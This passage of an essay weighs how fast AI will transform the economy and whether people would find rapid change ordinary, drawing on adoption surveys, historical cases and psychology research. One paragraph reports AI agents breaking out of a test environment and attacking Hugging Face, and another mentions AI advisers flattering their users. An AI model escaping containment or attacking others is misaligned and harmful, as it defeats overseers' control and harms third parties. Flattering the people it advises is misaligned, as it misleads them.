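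Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority used AI, often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 76% and 12% shows how much these figures depend on what a survey asks and who answers.

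A few users could also matter more than all the others. Alexander cares most about the AI companies themselves, politicians and their staff, and the armed forces. If AI companies use AI to speed up their own research, how quickly the average firm adopts it makes little difference. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this point where harm is concerned. They wrote in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026 that an attacker can misuse AI without going through slow organisational adoption (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). But a few enthusiastic firms can't double world output by themselves unless they grow enormously or take over the work of others.

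AI might also do much of the work needed to adopt it. In *Lab vs. Life* (2025), an assessment of the essay, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman suggests that AI could adapt itself to a job, where earlier technologies forced people to rearrange the job. This would reduce the cost of customising a general system for each use, which Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* describes as a major obstacle.

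The Brookings article draws on a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues (2024), *Beyond AI Exposure*. In one of the study's examples, a bakery employs five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A system that did the checking would save about $14,000 a year, less than it would cost to develop and run. At the prices of the time, only 23% of the wages paid for visual tasks were for work that employers could profitably automate. The study assumed that someone had to build or adapt a system for each task, so a general model that could do the checking after a short explanation might change the result.

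Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that better AI will remove most of the obstacles. AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation still delays the rest. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the problems this causes are obvious. They also note that OpenAI sends its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, so AI does not yet manage its own adoption.

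Alexander thinks the self-driving car is a poor guide to how fast AI will progress, because teenagers learn to drive in a few months. In his view, the slow progress of self-driving cars is evidence only that today's AI needs far more data than people do, and future AI may not.

This explains why the cars took so long to learn, but their developers also have to prove that they are safe. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more dangerous than American drivers, who cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with that same death rate would still have a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, since *e*^(−1.09 × 2.75) is about 0.05. An AI that learned to drive much faster would need just as many miles to pass this test.

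Finally, a system that replaces a worker may need less reorganisation than a tool that helps one. A designer needs time to learn new software, and their firm may have to change how it works to benefit from it. But a customer who used to pay for a drawing can switch to an image generator immediately. *AI as Normal Technology* mentions substantial job losses among copywriters and translators. Many of them sell finished text, so their customers can switch in the same way.

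Most jobs are harder to replace as a whole. A truck driver also inspects the vehicle, secures the load and does the paperwork. If AI takes over only the driving, the employer still needs someone to do the rest.

### Where the two camps agree

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Both sides think AI will be broadly a normal technology until there is *strong AGI*, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect workers to move to other tasks as AI takes over some of theirs, and industries to hand work over to AI slowly.

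Narayanan and Kapoor also agree with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it within ten years, and accept that their own view would then have failed. Strong AGI could learn new tasks better than the workers it had displaced, and would need much less help to fit into a firm. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about when strong AGI will arrive, rather than about the lesson of electricity. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would require long experience of real work, which no company can reproduce in a laboratory, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

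The two sides also shared some predictions. All five thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat human experts on most existing tests, including ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The best AI score on ARC-AGI-3 was below 1% in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the organisers' standard version of the test, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor expected high scores like this and think the tests are poor measures of real work, so the result doesn't count against their view.

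Another shared prediction was that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. This already looks doubtful in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warns that results without such proofs may contain errors.

There is also evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that an earlier test with charitable donations proved little, because people often give voluntarily, and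 they could say the same here. Their case for slow economic change doesn't depend on this prediction, but the result makes it harder to trust their view that people are already close to the limit of what is possible at such tasks.

### Adoption to late 2026

AI has spread very fast, measured by the number of people who use it at all. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023, 800 million in October 2025 and about 900 million in February 2026. These figures don't distinguish between heavy and light use, so a weekly user might write a company's software with ChatGPT or ask it for one recipe.

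Bick, Blandin and Deming measured both kinds of use in surveys of American adults. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) found that about 40% had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. If it raised output by 25% during those hours, as they assumed, output per hour across the economy would rise by 0.125% to 0.875%. In the St. Louis Fed's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, they put use at about 55% of adults and 5.7% of work hours. Under the same 25% assumption, that would raise output per hour by about 1.4% over the nearly three years since ChatGPT's release.

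The same surveys show that 55% of adults were using generative AI about three years after its first mass-market product, compared with about 30% for the internet and 20% for the personal computer at the same stage. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison ignores how many hours people spent using each technology and how much each cost. The first IBM personal computer cost at least $1,565 in 1981, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. For work, hours of use would be the better comparison, but there are no equally good figures for the personal computer's first years.

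AI is harder to compare with electricity. A home with an electricity supply is like a person with a phone and internet access, who could use AI but may not. A survey that counts a firm as an AI user because one employee has a chatbot measures something very different from the share of factory power that came from electric motors.

AI adoption has risen steadily among American firms. In mid-2025, about 9% told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. The Bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, which roughly doubled the share saying yes. That share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace, it would pass half of all firms in about five years. That is faster than electric motors spread through factories, but the share again includes firms that make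 any use of AI.

Large companies have moved faster without clear financial results. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%. The J-curve predicts something like this while firms are still reorganising, but it may also be that the agents don't work very well. Competition can also make firms pass savings on to customers instead of keeping them as profit.

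Software should show the effects early, because programmers have the best AI tools and can distribute their work instantly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between doing a task faster and producing more of what people want. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and find users, and people have only so much time for new apps. A 30% rise in releases is still large by ordinary economic standards, and some of the extra code may have improved existing products.

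The job figures are mixed as well. Kapoor and Narayanan report in their newsletter that the journalist Derek Thompson accepts their view of the labour market, because American growth is average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages are rising even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI. But in an update to their study of American payrolls, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This may be an early sign of replacement, since employers can stop hiring beginners without reorganising much, or it may have other causes.

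AI companies' revenue is the best evidence against this argument. Alexander argues that the simplest measure of how much AI matters to people is what they will pay for it. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, and in September 2026 Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that it was close to $70 billion. Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If both reports are right, the two companies have reached a combined revenue of roughly a tenth of one per cent of world output after less than four years of selling chatbots. A few more years of such growth would be hard to reconcile with a transition that takes decades, unless customers are paying for AI well before they know how to profit from it.

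Altman, whose company gains from every new customer, is impatient with the pace of AI adoption. The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Looking at what's possible, it does feel surprisingly slow."

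## Whether people living through rapid change find it ordinary

Altman finds the spread of AI slow, but he also expects people to find much faster change ordinary. Whether he is right depends on what "ordinary" means. It could mean that daily life goes on, with people working, cooking and raising children much as before. It could mean that surprise fades and people come to expect things that once astonished them, which is called *normalisation*. Or it could mean that institutions cope, with governments, courts and schools noticing new problems and dealing with them in time.

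Leaded petrol became a normal part of American life while public health institutions failed to deal with it. A filling station in Dayton, Ohio, first sold it in February 1923. The next year, several workers who made the additive hallucinated and died, and newspapers called it "loony gas". The manufacturer stopped sales for about a year, but a government committee found no good grounds for a ban and the alarm passed. A driver in 1950 would have noticed nothing unusual. By the 1960s nearly all American petrol contained lead, and the federal government did not order refiners to reduce it until 1973. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of the average American alive in 2015 by about 2.6 points.

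### Altman's gentle singularity

In writing about AI, a *singularity* is a point when progress becomes too fast for anyone to predict what follows. Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025, argues that the takeoff has started and that living through it will probably feel "impressive but manageable". His main reason is that expectations rise with the technology. People who were amazed that AI could write a good paragraph soon wondered when it would write a good novel. He thinks that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but also the world to get rich fast enough to try policies it could never afford before.

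Altman adds that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". An exponential curve does look this way from every point on it. If something doubles every year, it was about a thousandth of its current level ten years ago and will be about a thousand times that level in ten years. This is true whichever year you start from, so the curve has no sudden bend. But people's working hours and reading speed don't double every year, so the later years of growth could be much harder to live through than the earlier ones.

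In July 2026, Sam Altman went further and told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Earlier that month, agents running on OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Elon Musk also declared that the singularity had begun. Brian Jackson, of the research firm Info-Tech, disagreed because the agents were still pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could shut them down.

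As Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, Kurzweil's singularity is an unmistakable break, while Altman's begins when daily life still seems normal. Under Altman's version, almost any new capability can count as a sign that the singularity has arrived. His claim is also hard to test, since people can treat an uneventful year as evidence either that the singularity is gentle or that there isn't one.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, responded to the essay almost line by line in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He objects that people mostly ignore AI rather than being used to it. They are busy, so they pick up a few easy uses and never find out what else it can do. He includes himself, since he had not found time to work out everything the latest models could do for him. If he is right, life feels normal partly because people have barely begun to use what already exists.

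He also thinks Altman sets a very low bar for normality. People in 1000 BC loved their families and swam in lakes too, so Altman is predicting little more than that people will be alive.

Mowshowitz's most important objection concerns adaptation. Altman points out that workers found new things to do after the Industrial Revolution. Mowshowitz replies that earlier machines were tools, which left people as the most capable agents, whereas an AI that is better at everything would also be better at any new job. In chess, he notes, a person working with a computer could briefly beat a computer alone, but then the person stopped adding anything. Nobody can adapt to some changes, such as being killed or losing the resources needed to live. He also thinks people will have nothing left to manage once AI makes the decisions.

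Mowshowitz and Altman disagree largely about what AI will be able to do. Someone who accepts Mowshowitz's forecast could still agree with Altman that people would find each step unremarkable until quite late.

### How quickly surprise fades

Some of the best measurements of fading surprise come from research on the weather. For *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts by 12.8 million people in the United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted those containing weather words. For each county and week of the year, they compared the temperature with the local average for 1981–1990. Because only some counties had already had several years of unusual temperatures, the researchers could check whether people still remarked on the same temperature after repeated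 exposure.

In cold weeks, people at first posted more than usual on social media about temperatures 3°C below the old average, but after about five years of such weather they no longer did. They seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier, especially two to four.

Their mood did not recover in the same way. Moore and colleagues measured it by counting positive and negative words in posts that did not mention the weather. Unusual cold in cold weeks, and unusual heat in hot, humid ones, made these posts more negative, and still did so after five to ten years. People had stopped mentioning the weather but still minded it as much, which the researchers call a "boiling frog" effect, after the story of a frog that does not notice its water slowly heating. They calculated that even if greenhouse gas emissions stay very high, about a quarter of the years this century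 would feel cooler than Americans expected.

The study covers average temperatures and warns that people may not get used to floods or wildfires in the same way. Its results are less precise for heat than for cold. Someone who stops posting about the cold may still notice it but have nothing new to say.

Surprise at technology could fade faster than surprise at weather, because people can choose whether to use a chatbot and may come to like it. It could also fade more slowly, because AI keeps producing new kinds of event, while a cold week in January is much like the last one.

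The speed of change matters as well. If people's idea of normal is about four years out of date, the gap between what they expect and what they see is four years' worth of change. In the American climate, that is roughly a tenth of a degree, which year-to-year variation easily hides. If technology advanced at ten times the last century's average pace, the gap would equal forty years of progress at the old pace, as if someone with the expectations of 1985 had to live in 2025.

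Expectations about technology probably adjust in less than four years, since many people seem to have stopped marvelling at chatbots within months. But if a century of change happened in a decade, expectations would have to adjust ten times as fast as they do now to keep surprise at its usual level, and nothing in the weather study suggests they could.

### Guessing what comes next

If Altman means that the future looks steep to the people facing it, a good deal of research suggests the opposite. People tend to project exponential growth as nearly a straight line, so they underestimate future growth.

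In March 2020, when recorded infections in the United States were doubling about every three days, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to guess the number of cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). Participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

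In another of their experiments, participants learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then estimated the number 15 days later. The correct answer was 32 times the current number. Some people first estimated the number for days 3, 6, 9 and 12, and their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who guessed in one step. They also became somewhat more supportive of social distancing. So people can partly correct the error, at least when the subject is in the news every day and they are afraid of it.

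The same bias affects judgements of economic growth. Growth of 5% a year for 25 years compounds to about 239%, while adding 5% twenty-five times gives only 125%. *How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth* (Christandl and Fetchenhauer, 2009) found that both groups guessed too low whenever growth was above 1% a year, though experts were closer. A blog post on the study, *Pessimistic Bias Strikes Again?*, reports that about nine in ten participants underestimated a true figure of 239%. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) found that the bias was much smaller when people saw doubling times instead of growth rates.

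A low guess can be reasonable, because exponential growth in the real world usually stops. But if the growth continues, people who expect linear growth will be surprised repeatedly. This counts against the idea that rapid change would feel ordinary as it arrived. Hindsight bias could make it feel ordinary afterwards, once people had forgotten what they expected.

People also seem to expect too little change in themselves. For *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds, both of which covered the years from 30 to 40. At every age they could compare, people predicted less change than those ten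 years older remembered.

Faulty memory could produce the same gap, so Quoidbach and colleagues checked their results against a separate American study that had tested 3,808 people's personalities twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, similarity was 0.52 in the actual tests, 0.51 in people's memories of their earlier personalities, and 0.65 in their predictions. On average, people remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little.

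In a smaller experiment with 170 people, one group said they would pay an average of $129 now to see their favourite band in ten years' time. Another group said they would pay an average of $80 to see the band they had loved ten years earlier play next week.

Most of the participants came from the website of a French television programme about happiness, and about 80% of those were women. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a more interesting objection, which the journalist David Berreby describes. Suppose a person has five favourites, such as a food and a hobby, and each has a 40% chance of changing within ten years. The best guess for each is that it will stay the same, so a sensible person predicts no changes. Yet there is a 92% chance that at least one will change, and on average two will.

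This could explain the results on favourites, but not the same kind of gap in another group of 1,163 people, who said only how much they had changed or would change "as a person". The gap may still depend on where people live, because *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* reports that both remembered and expected change vary between cultures.

A newer study makes it harder to apply the result to technology. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various things change over a lifetime. The respondents rated personality as more stable than almost everything else, including health and income. In surveys that followed about 167,000 people in four countries, personality changed about as much as those other things, and often more. Wright and colleagues conclude that the mistake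 seems to be specific to personality. Someone who wrongly expects to be the same person in ten years may therefore still have reasonable expectations about the world.

### People who felt overwhelmed

The historian Henry Adams described being overwhelmed by a new technology. In 1900, aged 62, he visited the Great Exposition in Paris and kept returning to the dynamos, the machines that generated electricity. In *The Education of Henry Adams*, which he wrote in the third person and printed privately in 1907, he says he began to feel the forty-foot dynamos "as a moral force, much as the early Christians felt the Cross". He describes himself lying in the Gallery of Machines, "his historical neck broken by the sudden irruption of forces totally new".

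Adams also tried to measure what had shaken him. He estimated that the world's coal output had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, and he expected such growth to continue. He thought the human mind had kept up so far, but that from then on "it would need to jump".

Hardly anyone had electric light at home in 1900, so Adams was reacting to the newest machines rather than to a change in his daily life. His grandfather and great-grandfather had been presidents, and he had spent his career explaining history through politics and great men. The dynamo made that training seem useless to him. A factory worker who saw the same machines had less to lose from them, and might well have gone home impressed but untroubled. Adams also made his own failure the theme of his book, which gave him a literary reason to dwell on the shock.

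Seventy years later, the American journalist Alvin Toffler claimed that whole populations were starting to suffer in this way. He gave the name "future shock" to the stress and disorientation that come from too much change in too short a time, and his 1970 book with that title sold millions of copies. He divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of 62 years each. He wrote that people spent the first 650 in caves and that most of the goods in daily use had appeared during the 800th.

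Toffler's medical evidence is much weaker than his arithmetic. It came mainly from work by the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who gave points to events such as the death of a spouse (100), divorce (73) and marriage (50). Rahe and his colleagues scored about 2,700 sailors on three American cruisers and recorded who fell ill at sea. Toffler reported that the tenth of sailors with the most change in their lives had one and a half to two times as much illness as the tenth with the least. Across all the sailors, however, the correlation was only about 0.12, so the scores accounted for little more than 1% of the differences in illness. The list of events also contains no new technologies, so any link it shows between events like divorce and illness isn't evidence that inventions like television make people ill.

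War and politics could explain much of the feeling Toffler described. His readers had just lived through the assassinations of the 1960s, riots in American cities and the worst years of the Vietnam War. The Austrian writer Stefan Zweig, born in 1881, separated technological change from political upheaval more clearly. In *The World of Yesterday* (1942) he remembers electric light, the telephone and the aeroplane as sources of pride. He lost the world he knew to the First World War, then to inflation, then to the Nazis, who drove him into exile. Technology made the wars far more destructive, but Zweig had been happy to live with the inventions themselves.

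Post-war Japan is a better test because it changed very quickly in peacetime. Its output grew by about 10% a year in the 1960s. Fewer than one in ten urban households had a television in 1957, and nine in ten had one by 1965. The economist Richard Easterlin reported that income per person rose fivefold between 1958 and 1987 while average life satisfaction barely moved. Other economists have since argued that changes in the survey questions hid a rise in satisfaction, but neither finding suggests that people were in shock.

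In China, consumption per person rose at least fourfold between 1990 and 2010. Easterlin and his colleagues found that life satisfaction fell for about the first ten years, then recovered but ended no higher than it began. They blame the fall mainly on the loss of secure jobs at state companies and the pensions and health care that came with them. People appear to have minded the failure of those institutions much more than the new goods in the shops. Japan and China were both copying technologies that other countries already had, so people and governments could more easily predict what was coming.

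### The century at two, ten and a hundred times its speed

Americans have already experienced something close to a century of change in fifty years. By Gordon's figures, output per hour grew nearly twice as fast from 1920 to 1970 as it has since. The earlier period included the Depression and a world war, and American institutions changed a great deal, but elections, courts and schools kept working throughout.

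There is no precedent for change ten times as fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that technological progress would outpace everything that can't speed up with it, including human thought, conversation and learning. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining the century from 1925 to 2025 with everybody awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The inventions would arrive on their actual dates, but people would have a tenth of the time to understand them.

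The table compares events that would speed up with periods that would not:

| | Actual speed | Twice | Ten times | A hundred times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis | 13 days | 6.5 days | 31 hours | 3 hours |
| Leaded petrol, from first sale to federal limits | 50 years | 25 years | 5 years | 6 months |
| Progress during one presidential term | 4 years' worth | 8 years' worth | 40 years' worth | 400 years' worth |
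| Progress while a child is at school (13 years) | 13 years' worth | 26 years' worth | 130 years' worth | 1,300 years' worth |

President John F. Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962. Many of his advisers at first favoured bombing them. Six days later he announced a naval blockade instead, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to back down. At ten times the speed, Kennedy would have had about 14 hours to decide. His brother Robert, who took part in the discussions, later wrote that a decision made in twenty-four hours, about six times faster than the actual one, would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

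Some delays would not have shrunk. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington, more than a third of a 31-hour crisis and about four times the length of a three-hour one.

A real crisis would not necessarily run ten times as fast, because people set much of its pace. But Kennedy's deadline in the Cuban Missile Crisis depended on how quickly Soviet crews could get the missiles ready to fire. If machines had done that work in a tenth of the time, he would have had a tenth of the time to decide, even if his advisers talked no faster.

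Leaded petrol shows the same problem without a crisis. At ten times the speed, it might have spread to nearly every car in about four years instead of forty. Some of the most influential evidence against it came from a 1979 study in which the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman compared the lead in young children's baby teeth with their IQ scores. Children lose their first baby teeth at about six, so no amount of extra research effort would have produced that study before the lead was everywhere. (A faster world might have found another method, such as testing blood.)

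At a hundred times the speed, a month would bring about eight years of progress. People could then carry on with daily life only by ignoring most of what was happening, much as Mowshowitz says they do with AI now. Even Amodei doubts that progress could go this fast.

### Waiting for a new generation

Some of the twentieth century's changes happened partly because old people retired or died and young people took their place. About 41% of American workers had farm jobs in 1900, and about 2% did in 2000. Few farmers had to take up office work in middle age, because many of their children went straight into other work. In *The Human Side of Structural Transformation* (2022), Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo estimate that new generations entering the labour market account for nearly half of the worldwide fall in farm employment over the century.

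If people work for about forty years, the entire workforce turns over more than twice in a century, but only about a quarter of workers retire in a decade. If a shift between occupations like the twentieth century's had to happen in a decade, most people in the declining jobs would have to retrain, retire early or go without work.

Scientific progress may also depend on turnover among researchers. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 leading life scientists who died while still active. After a death, researchers who had never worked with the scientist published about 8.6% more papers in that scientist's field. The effect is modest, and AI systems doing research could presumably take up new ideas without this turnover. The human officials and funders who decide what to do with the results might be slower.

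Attitudes can change much faster than one generation replaces another. American support for same-sex marriage rose quickly after the late 1980s, and the sociologist Dawn Baunach found that most of the rise up to 2010 came from people changing their minds. But this still took more than twenty years, after long public argument, and the compressed calendar would allow only about two years.

### Whether decisions can speed up too

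One reply is that AI would help people make decisions as well as invent things. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems to check arguments as they are made, forecast better than the best human forecasters and warn politicians about the likely effects of a policy. They also suggest that AI negotiators could reach deals that people can't. Two governments could each entrust their secrets to a negotiating system, and the systems would report only the agreed terms and delete everything else.

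During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, an AI adviser could have compared the blockade with an air strike within minutes. It could not have told Kennedy things no American knew, such as that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons they could have used against an invasion. It also could not have made Khrushchev ready to retreat sooner. The thirteen days were valuable partly because they gave the Soviet side time to think.

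Leaders would also have to listen to AI advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that politicians can already get impartial experts but often choose advisers for loyalty or shared beliefs. When they wrote, in March 2025, officials in sensitive posts in the United States and Britain could not easily use the best publicly available AI models. An AI adviser might also flatter the person it works for. These problems are reasons to prepare early, but they don't show that AI advice would be useless.

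Governments can move very fast in an emergency without AI. On 9 March 1933, during a banking panic, Congress passed an emergency banking law within a day, although most members of the House had not seen a copy. In March 2020, Congress passed a law providing about $2 trillion in relief within two weeks of the declaration of a national emergency over the coronavirus. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link so that messages would no longer take half a day.

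Acting quickly in 2020 made fraud easier. The inspector general of the agency that ran the pandemic loans to small businesses later estimated that fraudsters may have received more than $200 billion of about $1.2 trillion. Emergency procedures also suit a single, widely recognised crisis. A decade with a century's worth of new weapons, medicines and industries would produce many crises at once, and officials who treated each one as an emergency would have little time to check for mistakes.

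When people get used to rapid change, they find it harder to recognise an emergency. If each new AI system is only modestly better than the last, they may never agree that something exceptional is happening. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes choosing a trigger in advance, such as the point at which AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. This is a sensible solution, although the companies doing that research would have to measure their own progress honestly. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest slowing the fastest period, for example by requiring tests before release, or spreading the change out by letting it start earlier.

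### How people experience AI so far

Surveys suggest that AI has become familiar but not welcome. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Pew Research Center, 2025) surveyed about 5,000 American adults that June. About six in ten said they interacted with AI at least several times a week. Half were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned.

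When Pew asked the same question in earlier surveys, the share who were mainly concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared. It rose to 52% by August 2023 and then hardly changed for two years. If people were simply getting used to AI, the share should have started to fall. This looks a little like the weather study, in which people stopped remarking on the cold but still disliked it. Pew's question is partly about the future, though, so someone can be worried about AI while finding it ordinary today.

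Attitudes to AI vary widely between countries. In another Pew survey from 2025, a median of 34% of adults across 25 countries were mainly concerned and 16% mainly excited. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, at about half of adults, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. People in all three countries can use much the same chatbots, so the difference probably has more to do with politics, jobs and trust in government than with the speed of the technology.

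Many people have also had little AI to get used to at work. Gallup reported in January 2026 that only 12% of American employees used AI daily at work and about half never used it. For that half, AI at work is still more of a novelty, as the dynamo was for Adams, than an ordinary part of life like electric light.

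## Why forecasts of fast change sound like science fiction

People who accept the twentieth century as history often dismiss a forecast of similar change in the next ten years as science fiction. Those who take the forecast seriously have an argument in reply:

1. In 1900, an accurate account of the coming century would have sounded like fiction to an educated person.
2. The events in that account happened.
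3. So a forecast can sound like fiction and still be true, which makes sounding like fiction weak evidence against it.

The first premise is plausible, though hard to test. Nobody had flown an aeroplane in 1900, and an account of the coming century would have had to include twelve men on the Moon, a bomb that could destroy a city and the end of smallpox. The astronomer Richard Woolley was still calling space travel bilge in 1956, more than ten years after rockets first reached space.

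The conclusion also depends on how often false forecasts sound like fiction. Suppose a forecast has a 20% chance of being true before anyone considers how it sounds. If 80% of true forecasts about distant technology and 95% of false ones sound like fiction, sounding like fiction lowers that chance only to about 17%. If only 20% of true forecasts sounded like fiction, the chance would fall to 5%.

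The twentieth century suggests that a high share of true forecasts about the next hundred years sound like fiction. For forecasts about the next ten years, the share has probably been much lower. Someone in 1900 who heard an accurate account of 1910 would have found the aeroplanes startling but recognised most of the rest. A sceptic can therefore accept the whole argument and still say that no decade has brought as much change as AI forecasters predict. The forecasters reply that the pace is about to change, and we can't tell whether they are right from how their forecasts sound.

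The argument also doesn't support their forecast. Someone could use it just as well to defend a forecast of perpetual motion machines. Altman expects AI to make the world rich, and Yudkowsky expects it to kill everyone. Both futures sound like science fiction, but at most one can happen.

*Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, from the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a technology's appearance in a story is no evidence either way about whether it will arrive, because science fiction writers are neither prophets nor reliably wrong. The supplement also claims that expecting a "normal" future seems to require believing that machines will never surpass human intelligence. That doesn't follow, since Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks and still expect the change to take decades.

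A better defence of the science fiction label is that dramatic forecasts usually fail. If the world changes drastically in one year out of fifty, someone who predicts every year that nothing much will happen is right 98% of the time. According to the supplement, this rule of thumb works well but fails exactly when being wrong matters most.

### Why the past escapes the label

People believe in the Moon landing because there is film, moon rock and the testimony of thousands of engineers. There is no such evidence for a forecast, so it is reasonable to believe forecasts less. But hindsight bias also makes the past seem less surprising than it was.

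The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this in 1975, in a paper that a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Students read a description of an obscure event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The description included details such as the number of Gurkhas, only about 12,000. The students then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the description. The other four groups were each also told that a different outcome had occurred, so most of these groups were told something false.

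| Outcome | Estimate by students who did not know the result | Estimate by students who had read that this was the result |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate without one | 12% | 27% |

Reading a result made the students think it had been more likely, whichever result it was. It also changed which facts in the passage they thought mattered. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and they still overestimated how much they would have known. In a third, students overestimated what other people had known.

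Later researchers have had mixed success in repeating this. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of a database of replications, lists two attempts that failed and one, with 890 participants, that succeeded. A more recent experiment, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found average estimates of 61% in hindsight and 50% in foresight. But participants who had already judged in hindsight lowered their estimates from 59% to 49% when asked to judge in foresight. So people may be able to set aside what they know if asked in the right way. An effect of ten or twenty percentage points is also too small to make an absurd idea seem obvious.

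Familiarity with past changes is probably a bigger reason why forecasts of fast change sound like science fiction. In 1964 the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use the screens of their telephones to study documents and read passages from books. People who now read on their phones may hardly notice that this was a prediction. One of the people who checked Asimov's forecasts decades later often smirked at a claim, then realised that it had come true under another name.

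Historians tend to write about one invention at a time. A history of aviation describes how each aircraft improved a little on the last, but it doesn't cover penicillin or the transistor. MacAskill and Moorhouse's imaginary decade sounds fantastic largely because it fits all of these inventions into ten years.

### A singularity that ended in 1918

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in his blog post *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) that the singularity has already happened. (An event's past light-cone is everything that could have influenced it.) He says the singularity was the Industrial Revolution, or the "long nineteenth century", and was over by the end of 1918.

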